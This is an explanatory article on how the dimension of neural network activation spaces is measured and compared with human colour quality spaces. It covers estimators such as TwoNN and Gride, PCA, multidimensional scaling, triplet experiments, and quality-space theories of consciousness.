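# The intrinsic dimension of neural network representations compared with human quality spaces

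## Quality spaces, network representations and three meanings of dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a neural network representation is the number of independent ways the network's internal state varies as its inputs vary. Psychologists and philosophers count something similar in people. The colours people see fit into a space of about three dimensions, in which similar colours lie close together. A layer of an artificial neural network has hundreds or thousands of units, the simple computing elements whose outputs make up its state, but researchers often estimate that this state varies in only about ten to a hundred independent ways. Whether the two numbers are comparable depends on what each one measures and on which inputs. Researchers use the word "dimension" for at least three different quantities.

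The human side of the comparison starts from mental qualities, the properties of perceptual states by which a perceiver tells things apart. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, the tomato is red, and the state of seeing it has a reddish character without itself being red. Berger and Brown, in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, explain this reddish character, or "mental red", by its place among colour qualities, which corresponds to the place of red among the colours of objects. The philosopher Austen Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, likewise distinguishes how the tomato appears from the property of the perceiver's internal state that makes it appear that way.

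A quality space is an arrangement of the mental qualities of one family, such as colours, by their similarity or discriminability. Hue, saturation (how vivid the colour is) and brightness are enough to describe coloured lights and small patches under laboratory conditions. Hue is represented as an angle, saturation as distance from a central grey axis, and brightness as height. Clark limits the number three to such samples. Brown does not occur among isolated lights, because a surface looks brown only next to something brighter, and gloss, translucency, shadow and mist all require further dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore depends on the stimulus set, the collection of inputs used to measure it.

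Clark also uses the quality space to infer something about the perceiver's internal states. If it takes three independent variables to describe which colours a person can tell apart, the person's internal states must differ in at least three independent ways, since information lost at that stage cannot reappear later in behaviour. The argument establishes only a minimum, so the states could have more structure, though Clark sees no reason to suppose that they do.

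### Two ways to build the space

Clark builds the space from relations of qualitative similarity. The experimenter uses stimuli that can be repeated exactly, with the same mixture of wavelengths, size and background. Observers report which stimuli match, which ones they can tell apart, and which of two stimuli looks more like a third. These reports can be used to order the qualities because matching is not transitive. If x matches y and y matches z, but an observer can tell x from z, then the quality of y belongs between those of x and z. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) then turns many such judgements into a space by searching for positions whose distances agree with the judged dissimilarities.

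The points in the finished space are qualities, and Clark holds that no stimulus belongs in the definition of any of them. Physically different mixtures of light can look identical, and the same light can look greenish to an eye that has just adapted to red. When people with normal colour vision are asked to pick the chip that is neither yellowish nor bluish from an array of greenish chips, each person picks the same chip every time, but different people pick different chips. The pattern of relations among colours does generalise across people, and Clark defines each colour by its place in that pattern. Orange, for example, is roughly the colour midway between red and yellow and more similar to either than to turquoise.

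In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, David Rosenthal (2025) starts from the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest difference between two stimuli that a perceiver can reliably detect. Detection counts as reliable when the participant marks the pair as different on a certain share of trials, sometimes 50%, sometimes more. An experimenter takes one colour sample, changes it physically until the perceiver just notices a difference, and continues from there in every way the stimulus can vary. The space has a boundary where further change produces something the perceiver cannot perceive at all. The result is a map of discriminable stimuli. It becomes a map of mental qualities on the premise that nobody could tell two stimuli apart if both produced the same quality. The number of JNDs between two stimuli then measures how much the corresponding qualities differ.

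Rosenthal objects to the similarity route because it relies on introspection. In colour-matching experiments that he cites, participants were slower and less accurate when they had to match how colours subjectively looked than when they had to match the surfaces themselves. Judging relative similarity is even more demanding. Orange is plainly closer to red than to green, but it is hard to see how to decide whether red is closer to turquoise than to forest green. JNDs avoid such questions and can also be measured in animals, which experimenters can train to respond differently to different stimuli. They may also reveal differences that participants are not aware of, since some participants judge two very similar colours identical and yet register the difference in a matching task.

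Rosenthal concedes that nobody would build a space one JND at a time, and accepts MDS as a practical shortcut. Clark had objected that JNDs are not all the same size, so they do not measure distance uniformly. Rosenthal replies, without giving figures, that this variation is arguably minor compared with the problems of any other measure.

The two positions are closer than Rosenthal's criticism suggests. Clark's instruction to "mention no stimuli" applies to defining a quality once the space exists, and the evidence for the space still comes from people discriminating and comparing stimuli. They disagree mainly about scale, since Rosenthal defines a quality by its barely distinguishable neighbours, while Clark defines it by its relations to the other qualities across the space. This affects how dimensions are counted, because the number of directions in which one can take a small step from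 a quality can differ from the number of axes needed to contain the whole space.

### Why researchers ask about machines

Quality-space theory aims to explain what distinguishes one mental quality from another. It does not address what makes a mental state conscious, and Rosenthal thinks that mental qualities often occur without consciousness. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious when its subject is suitably aware of being in it. Berger and Brown describe Rosenthal's quality-space and higher-order-thought theories as independent and complementary. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, but on the combined view, to see red consciously is to be aware of oneself, through a thought, as being in a visual state with mental red.

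Perceptual reality monitoring, a newer theory in this family, holds that a perceptual state becomes conscious when a monitoring mechanism classifies it as a reliable signal rather than noise. It also holds that consciousness is impossible without qualities, which it explains using quality-space theory. These claims about qualities brought quality spaces into the assessment of AI systems. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the main scientific theories of consciousness and drew from them 14 "indicator properties", features that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. Its working hypothesis was that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. The fourth indicator from higher-order theories, HOT-4, is "sparse and smooth coding generating a 'quality space'".

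Coding is sparse when relatively few neurons represent each quality, and smooth when it varies continuously instead of sorting stimuli into absolute categories. The indicator is based on the idea that experiencing the red of a tulip requires implicitly grasping that it is similar to the red of an apple and different from the green of a new leaf. A sparse and smooth code might provide that grasp.

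Butlin and colleagues write that this condition "may be relatively readily met in AI". Each layer of a deep neural network already provides a smooth space, in which a continuous range of activations represents a continuous range of inputs. Engineers can make the code sparse with familiar techniques, such as penalising large activations during training. However, meeting HOT-4 alone would do little to show that a system is conscious, because it is only one of four conditions that perceptual reality monitoring theory treats as necessary. The other three concern noisy or top-down perception, the monitoring mechanism, and an agent that forms beliefs and acts on the perceptions the monitor classes as reliable.

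HOT-4 does not specify a number of dimensions. A network could satisfy it whether its colour states varied in two independent ways or two hundred. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a later framework for assessing AI consciousness, includes a "smooth representational space" in its description of a world model, but does not specify how many dimensions that space should have either.

Whether the dimension of a quality space should matter depends partly on how quality spaces bear on experience. Fleming and Shea's *Quality space computations for consciousness* distinguishes two hypotheses. On the modest one, a subject experiences similarities only between qualities actually present in the experience, just as a thermometer reading belongs to an ordered scale but does not represent the rest of it. The dimension of a quality space would then describe a perceiver's repertoire. On the bolder one,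 the structure of the entire space affects what each experience is like, much as the dot on a phone's map shows the user's position relative to everything else on the screen. Adding a dimension could then change what it is like to see red.

### Units, layers and manifolds

The nearest thing to a quality space in a network is the space of its activations. For each input, every unit in a layer has a numerical value, and the list of these values is the activation vector. The vector is a point in a space with one axis per unit, so a layer with 4,096 units has a space with 4,096 axes. The distance between two inputs is usually the Euclidean distance between their activation vectors x and y, which is the square root of the sum of (xᵢ − yᵢ)² over all units i. *Engineering Sentience* (2025) uses this distance to measure how alike two stimuli are for the network, so the location of a stimulus fixes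 its similarity to all the others.

Distances of this kind are easy to compute, but a space of activations can carry information about colour without having the shape of colour space. For example, Fleming and Shea report that a simple linear decoder can recover colours from activity in visual area V1 or V4, but that only the activity in V4 reflects the human colour quality space. Similarly, a decoder might recover colours from a network layer whose activations don't reflect that space.

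A layer's activation vectors for a set of stimuli form a cloud of points that usually occupies a small part of the available space. The representation manifold is the surface, possibly curved, on or near which these points lie. The same layer can have a different manifold for a different stimulus set.

"Dimension" can refer to three numbers. The first, the nominal width N, is the number of units in the layer. The designer chooses it, and it doesn't depend on the inputs.

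The linear dimension is the number of straight axes needed to hold all the points. In data without noise, researchers can find it by subtracting the average activation vector from every point and counting how many independent directions the resulting vectors span. Real activations contain noise that spreads a little in almost every direction, so researchers use measures that give more weight to the axes with more variance.

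The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on the manifold. It cannot exceed the linear dimension, which in turn cannot exceed N.

### One loop, three answers

Hues show how much these numbers can differ. If saturation and brightness stay constant while hue changes, red passes through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) points out that human colours form a ring even though the wavelengths of light form a line, so qualities need not be arranged in the same way as the physical stimuli.

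A single number, an angle θ, specifies a hue's position on the loop. Hue can vary only forwards or backwards along the loop, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. Its linear dimension is 2 because the loop fits in a plane but not on a straight line. Cutting the loop and laying it flat would put purple and red, which are neighbours, at opposite ends.

Now put the loop into a layer of 4,096 units. Let the activation vector for hue θ be

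x(θ) = c + r(u cos θ + v sin θ),

where c is a fixed vector, r is the radius of the loop, and u and v are two perpendicular directions of length 1 in the space of activations. Unit i then has the activity cᵢ + r(uᵢ cos θ + vᵢ sin θ). Every unit may change whenever the hue changes, and someone who recorded the units one by one would find thousands of varying signals. All of them depend on a single angle, and all the points lie in a single plane. The nominal width is 4,096, the linear dimension 2 and the intrinsic dimension 1.

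The linear dimension can also grow without adding any hues. Suppose the layer also carries cos 2θ and sin 2θ along two further perpendicular directions. The loop then bends out of its plane and needs four axes. Each further multiple of the angle adds two more axes. With 2,048 multiples, counting θ itself, the loop would need all 4,096 axes of the layer, but one angle would still specify any point on it. Units that each respond only to a narrow band of hues produce such a heavily bent loop. A sparse code like the one HOT-4 describes can therefore have a high linear dimension and a very low intrinsic dimension.

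A richer stimulus set also changes the intrinsic dimension. In the simple flat arrangement, varying saturation along with hue fills in the loop to make a disc, and both dimensions are 2. Varying brightness too makes a solid, and both dimensions are 3. Saying that colour space has three dimensions is therefore seldom misleading for the full range of colours, but it can be for hues alone.

Clark's and Rosenthal's methods can likewise give different numbers for the same hues. JND steps go around the hue loop in one direction or the other, which suggests a dimension of 1. MDS places the hues in a space with straight axes, where keeping purple next to red requires a circle in a plane, which suggests 2. Both numbers are correct, since 1 is the intrinsic dimension and 2 is the linear dimension.

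Neuroscientists make the same distinction for populations of neurons. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, connect the intrinsic dimension with the variables that a population encodes, and the linear dimension with how the population processes them. They call the linear dimension "embedding dimensionality", but some machine-learning papers use "embedding dimension" for the number of units in a layer. For the simple hue loop in the 4,096-unit layer, the embedding dimension is 2 in the neuroscientists' sense and 4,096 in the machine-learning sense.

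## How dimension is estimated from points and from judgements

The hue loop's dimension can be read from its formula, but real layers have no such formula. Researchers have to estimate a layer's dimension from the distances between a finite sample of activation vectors, usually a few hundred to tens of thousands. Most human experiments collect people's judgements of which stimuli look alike instead of activation vectors, and these judgements need different methods.

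### Counting neighbours

Many estimators are based on how quickly the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r increases. If the points are spread evenly, doubling r multiplies the count by two on a line, four on a flat sheet and eight in a solid. In general, the count grows as r to the power d, where d is the dimension. If it goes from 50 to 400 when r doubles, then d is log 8 divided by log 2, which is 3.

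A curved surface looks flat only from close up, so the exact definition uses ever smaller radii. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a randomly drawn activation vector falls within r of the point x. The pointwise dimension at x is

d(x) = lim (r → 0) log μ(B(x, r)) / log r.

If the probability equals C·r^d for some constant C, its logarithm is log C + d log r. Dividing by log r gives d + (log C)/(log r), which tends to d as r shrinks to zero. The constant C reflects how densely the points lie around x and does not affect the limit.

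This limit is a property of the distribution that produced the points. A finite sample has no intrinsic dimension of its own, because a one-dimensional curve can always be drawn through all its points, as Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025). Any estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the points come from a reasonably smooth surface, and must use radii large enough to contain some neighbours.

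### TwoNN: two neighbours per point

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, an estimator that needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It uses their ratio, m = r₂/r₁, which is never less than 1.

A short argument gives the distribution of m. Draw a ball around a point, reaching out to its second neighbour. Exactly one other point, the first neighbour, lies inside. If the density is constant across the ball, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in it. A smaller ball with the same centre and radius r₂/s has s^(−d) times the volume, so the first neighbour falls inside it with probability s^(−d). That happens exactly when m is at least s. So

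P(m ≥ s) = s^(−d),

and differentiating gives the probability density of m,

f(m) = d · m^(−(d+1)), for m ≥ 1.

Facco and colleagues derived the same formula by comparing the volume of the inner ball with the volume of the shell between the two neighbours. The formula does not include the local density of points, so crowded and sparse regions give the same distribution of ratios, as long as the density barely changes between a point and its second neighbour.

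The last step is to find the d that makes the observed ratios most probable. For N points, treated as independent, the logarithm of the likelihood is

N log d − (d + 1) Σ log mᵢ.

Its derivative with respect to d is N/d − Σ log mᵢ, which is zero when

d = N / Σ log mᵢ.

The estimated dimension, d, is 1 divided by the average natural logarithm of m, the ratio of a point's distance to its second neighbour to its distance to its first. If the average is 0.5, d is 2 and the second neighbour is typically about 65% farther away than the first, since a ratio of 1.65 has a logarithm of about 0.5. If the average is 0.05, d is 20 and the second neighbour is only about 5% farther away.

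Small errors in distance therefore change the estimate much more at high dimension. If an error lowers the average of log m by 0.01, an average of 0.5 becomes 0.49 and the estimate rises from 2 to 2.04, but an average of 0.05 becomes 0.04 and the estimate rises from 20 to 25. At a true dimension of 100 the average is only 0.01, so the same error would reduce it to zero and leave no finite estimate.

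There are other ways to estimate d from the same distribution. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes a version that needs only the median ratio, with d equal to log 2 divided by the logarithm of that median. Facco and colleagues fitted a line. If F(m) is the share of points with a ratio below m, then −log(1 − F(m)) equals d log m, so plotting −log(1 − F(m)) against log m should give a straight line through the origin with slope d. They left out the largest 10% of ratios because these can make the fit unstable.

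They tested TwoNN on artificial datasets of 2,500 points. It gave 2.01 for a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, which has an intrinsic dimension of 2 and a linear dimension of 3. It gave 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined so that no point lay near an edge. Leaving out the largest tenth of the ratios made little difference in those two cases, but it raised the estimate for a 20-dimensional cloud with extreme outliers from 6.05 to 22.16.

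TwoNN is still commonly used. For example, *Twins* (2026) applies the line-fitting version to 768-dimensional features from SigLIP, an image encoder, and reports an intrinsic dimension of about 15.

### Using more neighbours

An older estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, uses k neighbours of each point instead of two. Write Tᵢ for the distance from x to its i-th neighbour. The maximum-likelihood estimate at x is

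d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(T_k/Tᵢ) ]^(−1),

with the sum running from i = 1 to k − 1. For k = 2 there is a single term, log(T₂/T₁), and the formula becomes TwoNN's for one point. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that both methods aim at the pointwise dimension and reach it in the limit of unlimited data.

Extra neighbours reduce the effect of chance. With a slight change to the formula, the variance of the estimate at one point is about d²/(k − 3). For a true dimension of 20 and 20 neighbours, that is a standard deviation of nearly 5, so the estimate from a single point is unreliable and researchers have to combine many. The result also depends on how they combine them. For example, if two points with k = 2 have log m values of 0.5 and 0.01, their separate estimates are 2 and 100, and the ordinary average is 51.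 Averaging the logarithms first and then inverting gives 3.9. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2005 that maximum likelihood leads to this second method, which is the harmonic mean of the separate estimates. Binnie and colleagues confirmed that it does much better when neighbourhoods are small.

The drawback of using more neighbours is that the surface may curve and the density may change across the larger neighbourhood. In the smallest neighbourhoods, random noise can dominate the distances. It therefore helps to know how the estimate changes with scale. Facco and colleagues measured this by discarding points at random, which leaves the remaining points farther from their nearest neighbours, and running TwoNN again.

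Gride, short for "generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator", keeps all the points and repeats the measurement with more distant neighbours. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, compares the second neighbour with the first, then the fourth with the second, the eighth with the fourth, and so on. For the ratio m of the 2k-th distance to the k-th, the density is

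f(m) = d · (m^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k, k) · m^((2k−1)d+1)],

where B(k, k) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With k = 1 this is TwoNN's density again. For larger k no simple formula gives the best d, so a computer searches for it.

Doimo's example is a one-dimensional spiral of 20,000 points in a plane, with a little random noise added to each point. When neighbours are closer together than the typical size of the noise, the points look two-dimensional and the estimate is 2. When the distance between neighbours is more than about ten times the size of the noise, the noise hardly matters and the estimate is 1. In between, TwoNN with thinned data still favoured 2 when the average neighbour distance was about four times the noise, whereas Gride already favoured 1 at about three times.

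### Linear measures

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the method for estimating linear dimension. It finds the axis along which the points vary most, then the axis at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these axes are the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, written λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on.

One common measure is the number of axes needed to account for 90% of the total variance. Another is the participation ratio,

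PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If n axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is n. If the variance is uneven across those n axes, the ratio is below n. For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the sum is 6 and the sum of squares is 18, so the participation ratio is 6²/18 = 2. The first axis holds 67% of the variance and the first two hold 83%, so reaching 90% takes all three. The same points therefore have a linear dimension of 2 by the participation ratio and 3 by the 90% threshold.

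Linear measures and nearest-neighbour estimates can disagree by much more than that. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) reports both for the activations that photographs produce in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier. Reaching 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components, but TwoNN estimated the dimension at about 18. To check that TwoNN was not just producing low numbers, Ansuini and colleagues also applied it to a Gaussian cloud they generated with the same variances and correlations as the activations. The estimate for the cloud was about a hundred times larger than for the real activations, and it kept rising as they added points, whereas the estimate for the real activations stayed stable. The activations therefore have structure that their variances and correlations do not capture, which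 is what would happen if they lay on a strongly curved surface.

PCA can also estimate intrinsic dimension if a researcher applies it separately to small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat. It is difficult to decide which eigenvalues are large enough to count. Binnie and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding this on a six-dimensional surface in a 36-dimensional space. With 5,000 points and the default settings, the estimates ranged from 5.3 to 11.1. They also note that a neighbourhood of k points can never yield an estimate above k.

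### Which measures survive stretching

Clark objects that JNDs differ in size. A colour space measured in JNDs may therefore be a stretched version of one measured by judged similarity, with some regions expanded and others compressed. Neither a colour space nor a layer's activations have privileged units, so an estimate of dimension that changes under stretching partly reflects the choice of units.

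The intrinsic dimension does not depend on that choice. A bi-Lipschitz map changes every distance by a factor of at most L, up or down. It sends a ball of radius r to a region that contains all the mapped points within r/L of the new centre and none beyond Lr. In the formula for pointwise dimension, the factor L shifts log r by only a constant, log L, which becomes negligible as r shrinks, so the dimension stays the same. A Lipschitz map limits only how much distances can grow, so it may also collapse a direction. It can lower the intrinsic dimension but cannot raise it, which matters when comparing the layers of a network.

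The variance-based measures do depend on the units, even though rescaling an axis doesn't change the number of directions in which the points vary. In the cloud with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, halving all distances along the longest axis reduces the variance there from 4 to 1 and raises the participation ratio from 2 to 3. Tripling those distances instead raises the variance along that axis to 36 and lowers the participation ratio to 1.1, and one axis is then enough to account for 90% of the total variance.

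A stricter linear measure, the number of axes with any variance, stays the same under this kind of linear stretching. Bending can increase it, which is how the hue loop could need thousands of axes.

| Measure | Rotation or uniform rescaling | Stretching some straight axes more than others | Smooth bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| True intrinsic dimension | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| TwoNN, maximum-likelihood or Gride estimate from a finite sample | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
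| Number of axes with any variance | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
| Number of axes for 90% of variance | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
| Participation ratio | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |

The second row differs from the first because a finite sample has gaps. If stretching leaves the data much thinner in one direction than the typical distance between neighbours, that direction contributes almost nothing to the distances. The estimated dimension then drops, although the true dimension has not changed.

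### Scale, noise and sample size

Sometimes it makes sense to ignore directions in which the data barely vary. Facco and colleagues give the example of a large molecule with N atoms, whose shape can in principle vary in 3N ways. The atoms obstruct one another, so most of these variations are tiny, and a useful estimate would count only the "soft" directions in which the molecule moves appreciably.

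One proposal is to look for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate stays constant. One test used 50,000 points on a flat plane, with slight noise added in 20 other directions. With samples of about 1,000 points, TwoNN gave the correct answer of 2. Very small samples pushed the estimate down towards 1, since two points always lie on a line. Larger samples pushed it above 2, because neighbours were then close enough together for the noise to affect the estimate. To correct for this, the researcher also had to look at larger scales.

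Estimates from real data do not always have a clear plateau across scales. Doimo analysed 698 images of a face that varied in horizontal pose, vertical pose and light direction. TwoNN and Gride gave about 3.5 at small scales and about 4 at larger ones, fairly close to the three known factors. For 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, the estimates ranged from 8 to 13 depending on the scale. Nobody knows the true dimension of the digit images, and reporting a single figure would leave out how much the estimate depends on scale.

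Human quality spaces have a natural smallest scale, the just-noticeable difference (JND). Because a network layer has no such threshold, researchers who report its dimension have to choose a scale or show that the choice makes little difference.

Binnie and colleagues found that noise is most harmful when the space has many more dimensions than the surface inside it, as in network layers. Even noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 substantially changed the results of some estimators. On artificial data of fewer than six dimensions, TwoNN and Gride often did well with 625 or 1,250 points, and most estimators improved only slowly as the sample grew. No method did well on all the curved or unevenly sampled surfaces.

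### Underestimation at high dimension

Ansuini and colleagues report that TwoNN is very accurate up to a dimension of about 20. Above that it tends to underestimate, so they treat larger estimates as lower bounds. In their survey, Binnie and colleagues find that most estimators become unreliable above 6. Their test surfaces include strongly curved and unevenly sampled ones, so the dimension at which an estimator becomes unreliable depends on the shape of the data.

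Estimates fall further below the true dimension as that dimension increases. With 32,000 points drawn evenly from a cube, Doimo's Gride estimates for a true dimension of 2 were 1.97 and 1.98 at two scales. For a true dimension of 50, they were 34 at the smallest scale and 30 at a larger one.

Schulte and Rügamer ran a similar simulation with TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator. They drew 5,000 points evenly from solid balls of known dimension and repeated this 20 times for each dimension. Both methods underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension rose. Changing the number of neighbours did not remove it. The error came from the high intrinsic dimension rather than the number of coordinates, since placing a 50-dimensional ball in spaces with more and more coordinates barely changed the estimates. Ansuini and colleagues had likewise found no significant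 loss of accuracy in a space of 100,000 dimensions.

Much of the shortfall comes from points near the edge of the data. In a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, the share of the volume within 0.9 of the centre is 0.9^d. That is 81% for a disc but only 0.5% in 50 dimensions, where nearly every point lies close to the surface. Such a point has few neighbours on its outer side, which breaks the assumption of constant density. Sparse sampling increases the shortfall, because a point's nearest neighbours are then farther away and its neighbourhood includes more of the edge.

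These estimators can also err upwards. Binnie and colleagues compared two surfaces with a true dimension of 6, a sphere and the set of all rotations of four-dimensional space. As they included more neighbours, the maximum-likelihood estimate settled below 6 for the sphere and above 6 for the rotations. Noise also pushes most estimates up. It is reasonable to call a network's estimated dimension a lower bound if the network's manifold resembles a ball or a cube and its noise is small, but nobody can check the manifold's shape directly. Comparisons between layers are uncertain for the same reason, because two layers with the same intrinsic dimension but different shapes could give different estimates.

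### Multidimensional scaling and the stress curve

These methods are all hard to apply to human judgements. They need distances between hundreds or thousands of points, but laboratory experiments on perception often use fewer than a hundred stimuli and may record only which of two stimuli looks more like a third.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) builds a space from rated dissimilarities alone. The remaining mismatch between the ratings and the distances in that space is called "stress". Binnie and colleagues explain that the basic form, classical MDS, is mathematically equivalent to PCA. Other forms use a search instead of PCA's calculation, but they also return a linear dimension.

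The researcher supplies the number of dimensions, so choosing it requires a separate step. Researchers usually repeat the analysis with one dimension, two, three and so on, and plot the stress for each. Extra dimensions give the algorithm more freedom, so the best achievable stress never rises. Ideally it falls steeply until the space has enough dimensions and then levels off, leaving a "knee" in the curve. With noisy data, the curve may bend so gently that two researchers would put the knee in different places. Dimensions beyond the knee can also keep reducing the stress merely by fitting mistakes in people's judgements.

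### Testing whether another dimension helps

Künstle, von Luxburg and Wichmann (2022), in *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli*, estimate dimension by testing predictions instead of looking for a knee. Their data come from triplet tasks, in which an observer sees three stimuli and decides, for example, which of two is more similar to the third. The answers give only an order, so it does not matter whether an observer would use a rating scale evenly.

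An algorithm then looks for positions that agree with the answers. Suppose an observer judged stimulus j to be closer to i than k was. The algorithm adds a penalty of

max(0, dist(i, j) − dist(i, k) + 1)²,

which is zero once j is closer to i than k is by a margin of at least 1. It moves the points around to make the total penalty as small as possible. This takes far fewer answers than there are possible questions. Künstle and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 2dn log₂ n triplets for n stimuli in d dimensions. For 60 stimuli in three dimensions, that is about 2,100 out of more than 100,000 possible triplets.

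To choose the dimension, they split the triplets into ten parts, fit the positions to nine of them and count how many answers in the tenth part the positions predict correctly. They do this with each part as the test set and repeat the whole process ten times with different splits, which gives 100 accuracy scores for each number of dimensions. Adding a dimension almost always improves the fit to the nine parts, but it improves predictions for the tenth only if it captures something consistent in the observer's answers.

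A statistical test then compares the scores for each number of dimensions with the scores for the next. The 100 scores are not independent, because the splits share most of their data. The test corrects for this, so a difference must be about three and a half times larger than in an ordinary t-test to be significant. A second correction accounts for running several tests. The procedure returns the smallest number of dimensions for which adding one more does not significantly improve the score.

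Künstle and colleagues tested the procedure on 81 simulated datasets with one to eight true dimensions. It found the right number in 73% of them, and every error was an underestimate. With low noise, it was right in 25 of 27 cases. Collecting more triplets only partly made up for noisy answers.

Noise therefore tends to add spurious dimensions to nearest-neighbour estimates on activations, whereas it hides real dimensions in the triplet procedure. The same amount of noise in a human experiment and a network measurement could make the network appear to have more dimensions than the person, even if the two spaces were alike.

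### Results for hue, slant and distorted photographs

Künstle and colleagues first applied the procedure to human data using ratings of hue. In an earlier experiment, 18 observers had rated how red, yellow, green and blue each of 36 hues looked. Künstle and colleagues treated the four ratings as coordinates and generated triplets from the distances between hues. The procedure estimated a dimension of 2 for all three observers they analysed. This fits the colour circle, and using four ratings per hue did not guarantee it. Because the triplets did not come from direct comparisons, the result is more a check on the method than a new measurement of colour. It also confirms that the method estimates linear dimension, since the hue loop has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

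Eight observers compared pictures of dotted planes tilted at eight different angles. Only the tilt varied, but the procedure estimated one dimension for three observers, two for four and three for one. Künstle and colleagues suggest that some observers relied on several cues, such as the size, shape and density of the dots, or switched between them. That is plausible, but if perceived tilt followed a curved path, its linear dimension could also be 2 or 3 even though observers perceived only one thing changing. The triplet procedure cannot distinguish these explanations.

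The third dataset used 100 distorted versions of one landscape photograph, made by varying three settings of an image-distortion program. Three observers each answered about 6,000 triplet questions about them. The procedure estimated two dimensions for two observers, fewer than the number of settings, and three for the other. Since the procedure had never overestimated the dimension in the simulations, Künstle and colleagues conclude that for at least two observers, different combinations of settings looked much the same. The observers' high accuracy makes noise an unlikely explanation for the lower estimate. The number of physical variables in a set of stimuli is thus a poor guide to the perceived dimension, which was sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

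These dimensions are all small, and Künstle and colleagues doubt that any method could estimate large ones as well. Ten evenly spaced points cover a line reasonably well, but covering a square equally well takes 100, and a d-dimensional cube takes 10^d. A triplet experiment can distinguish two dimensions from three, but they consider it practically impossible to distinguish 50 from 60. Another problem is that very large experiments usually pool answers from many people. If different people attend to different features, the combined space can have more dimensions than any one person's, so a pooled estimate is not necessarily a lower bound for an individual.

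## Human colour: three dimensions by matching, up to seven by similarity

The usual figure of three dimensions for colour comes from experiments in which people match lights. Researchers who instead asked people how similar different colours look, or who varied a colour's surroundings, have proposed four, six or seven. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because some count the straight axes needed to plot the colours and others count the independent ways the colours can vary.

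### Why three primaries are enough

A light's spectrum is the amount of energy it has at each wavelength. The energy at each wavelength can vary independently, so the possible spectra form an infinite-dimensional space. In the nineteenth century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed that people with normal colour vision can still match any light by adjusting only the intensities of three fixed lights, called primaries. The only condition is that no mixture of two primaries may match the third (Ennis and Zaidi, 2019, *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*). Around the same time as Maxwell, the mathematician Hermann Grassmann worked out that if light A matches A′ and light B matches B′, then A and B together match A′ and B′ together.

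Both results follow from the way the eye first registers light, as Brainard, in *Proximity matters*, explains. The retina has three kinds of cone cell, each with its own light-sensitive pigment, and a cone's response depends only on how much light its pigment absorbs in total. Divide the visible range, from 400 to 700 nanometres, into 30 equal bands. Write eᵢ for a light's energy in band i, and lᵢ, mᵢ and sᵢ for the sensitivities of the long-, medium- and short-wavelength cones in that band. The three kinds of cone then absorb

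L = Σ lᵢeᵢ, M = Σ mᵢeᵢ, S = Σ sᵢeᵢ.

The cones reduce the light's intensities in 30 wavelength bands to three responses, so the spectrum can change in 27 independent ways without changing any cone's response. Finer bands would increase the number of intensities without limit, but there would still be only three responses. Matching a light means solving three equations, one for each cone type, for the intensities of the three primaries. If one intensity is negative, the experimenter adds that primary to the light being matched instead of to the mixture.

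*Colors and Things* (Koenderink, van Doorn and Gegenfurtner, 2020) defines a colour as a class of spectra that people cannot tell apart. For over 95% of people, these classes form a three-dimensional space. The space shows which lights look the same, but not what they look like or how different two of them look. Ennis and Zaidi point out that its axes can be stretched by any amount without changing any matches, so distances in different directions are not comparable.

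Matching does limit the dimension of appearance, however. As long as the surroundings and the state of the eye stay fixed, two lights with the same L, M and S look the same, so a light's appearance depends on three numbers. If appearance changes smoothly with those numbers, the colours of isolated patches have an intrinsic dimension of at most 3. Clark's argument from discrimination gives a minimum of 3. The linear dimension can still be higher if the set of colours is curved. Varying the surroundings adds more numbers, so it could raise the intrinsic dimension too.

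Comparisons between neighbouring colours are consistent with three dimensions. In *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026) had eight observers adjust a disc on a screen until it looked notably different from a reference colour. The observers did this for 35 reference colours, along seven lines through each. The differences were about ten times larger than a just-noticeable difference. Around every reference colour, a large enough change in any direction was visible, which rules out fewer than three dimensions. The experiment could not have revealed a fourth, because the screen's colours vary only in their amounts of red, green and blue.

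### From a circle to seven axes

In 1954 Gösta Ekman published similarity ratings for 14 colours with wavelengths from 434 to 674 nanometres. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for the R language, 31 people rated each pair from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical). Roger Shepard later applied MDS to these data and found that the hues formed a circle, a result that *Sphericity in cognition* (Sokolov, 2002) credits to him. A circle lies in a plane, so this agrees with the linear dimension of 2 that Künstle and colleagues found for hue.

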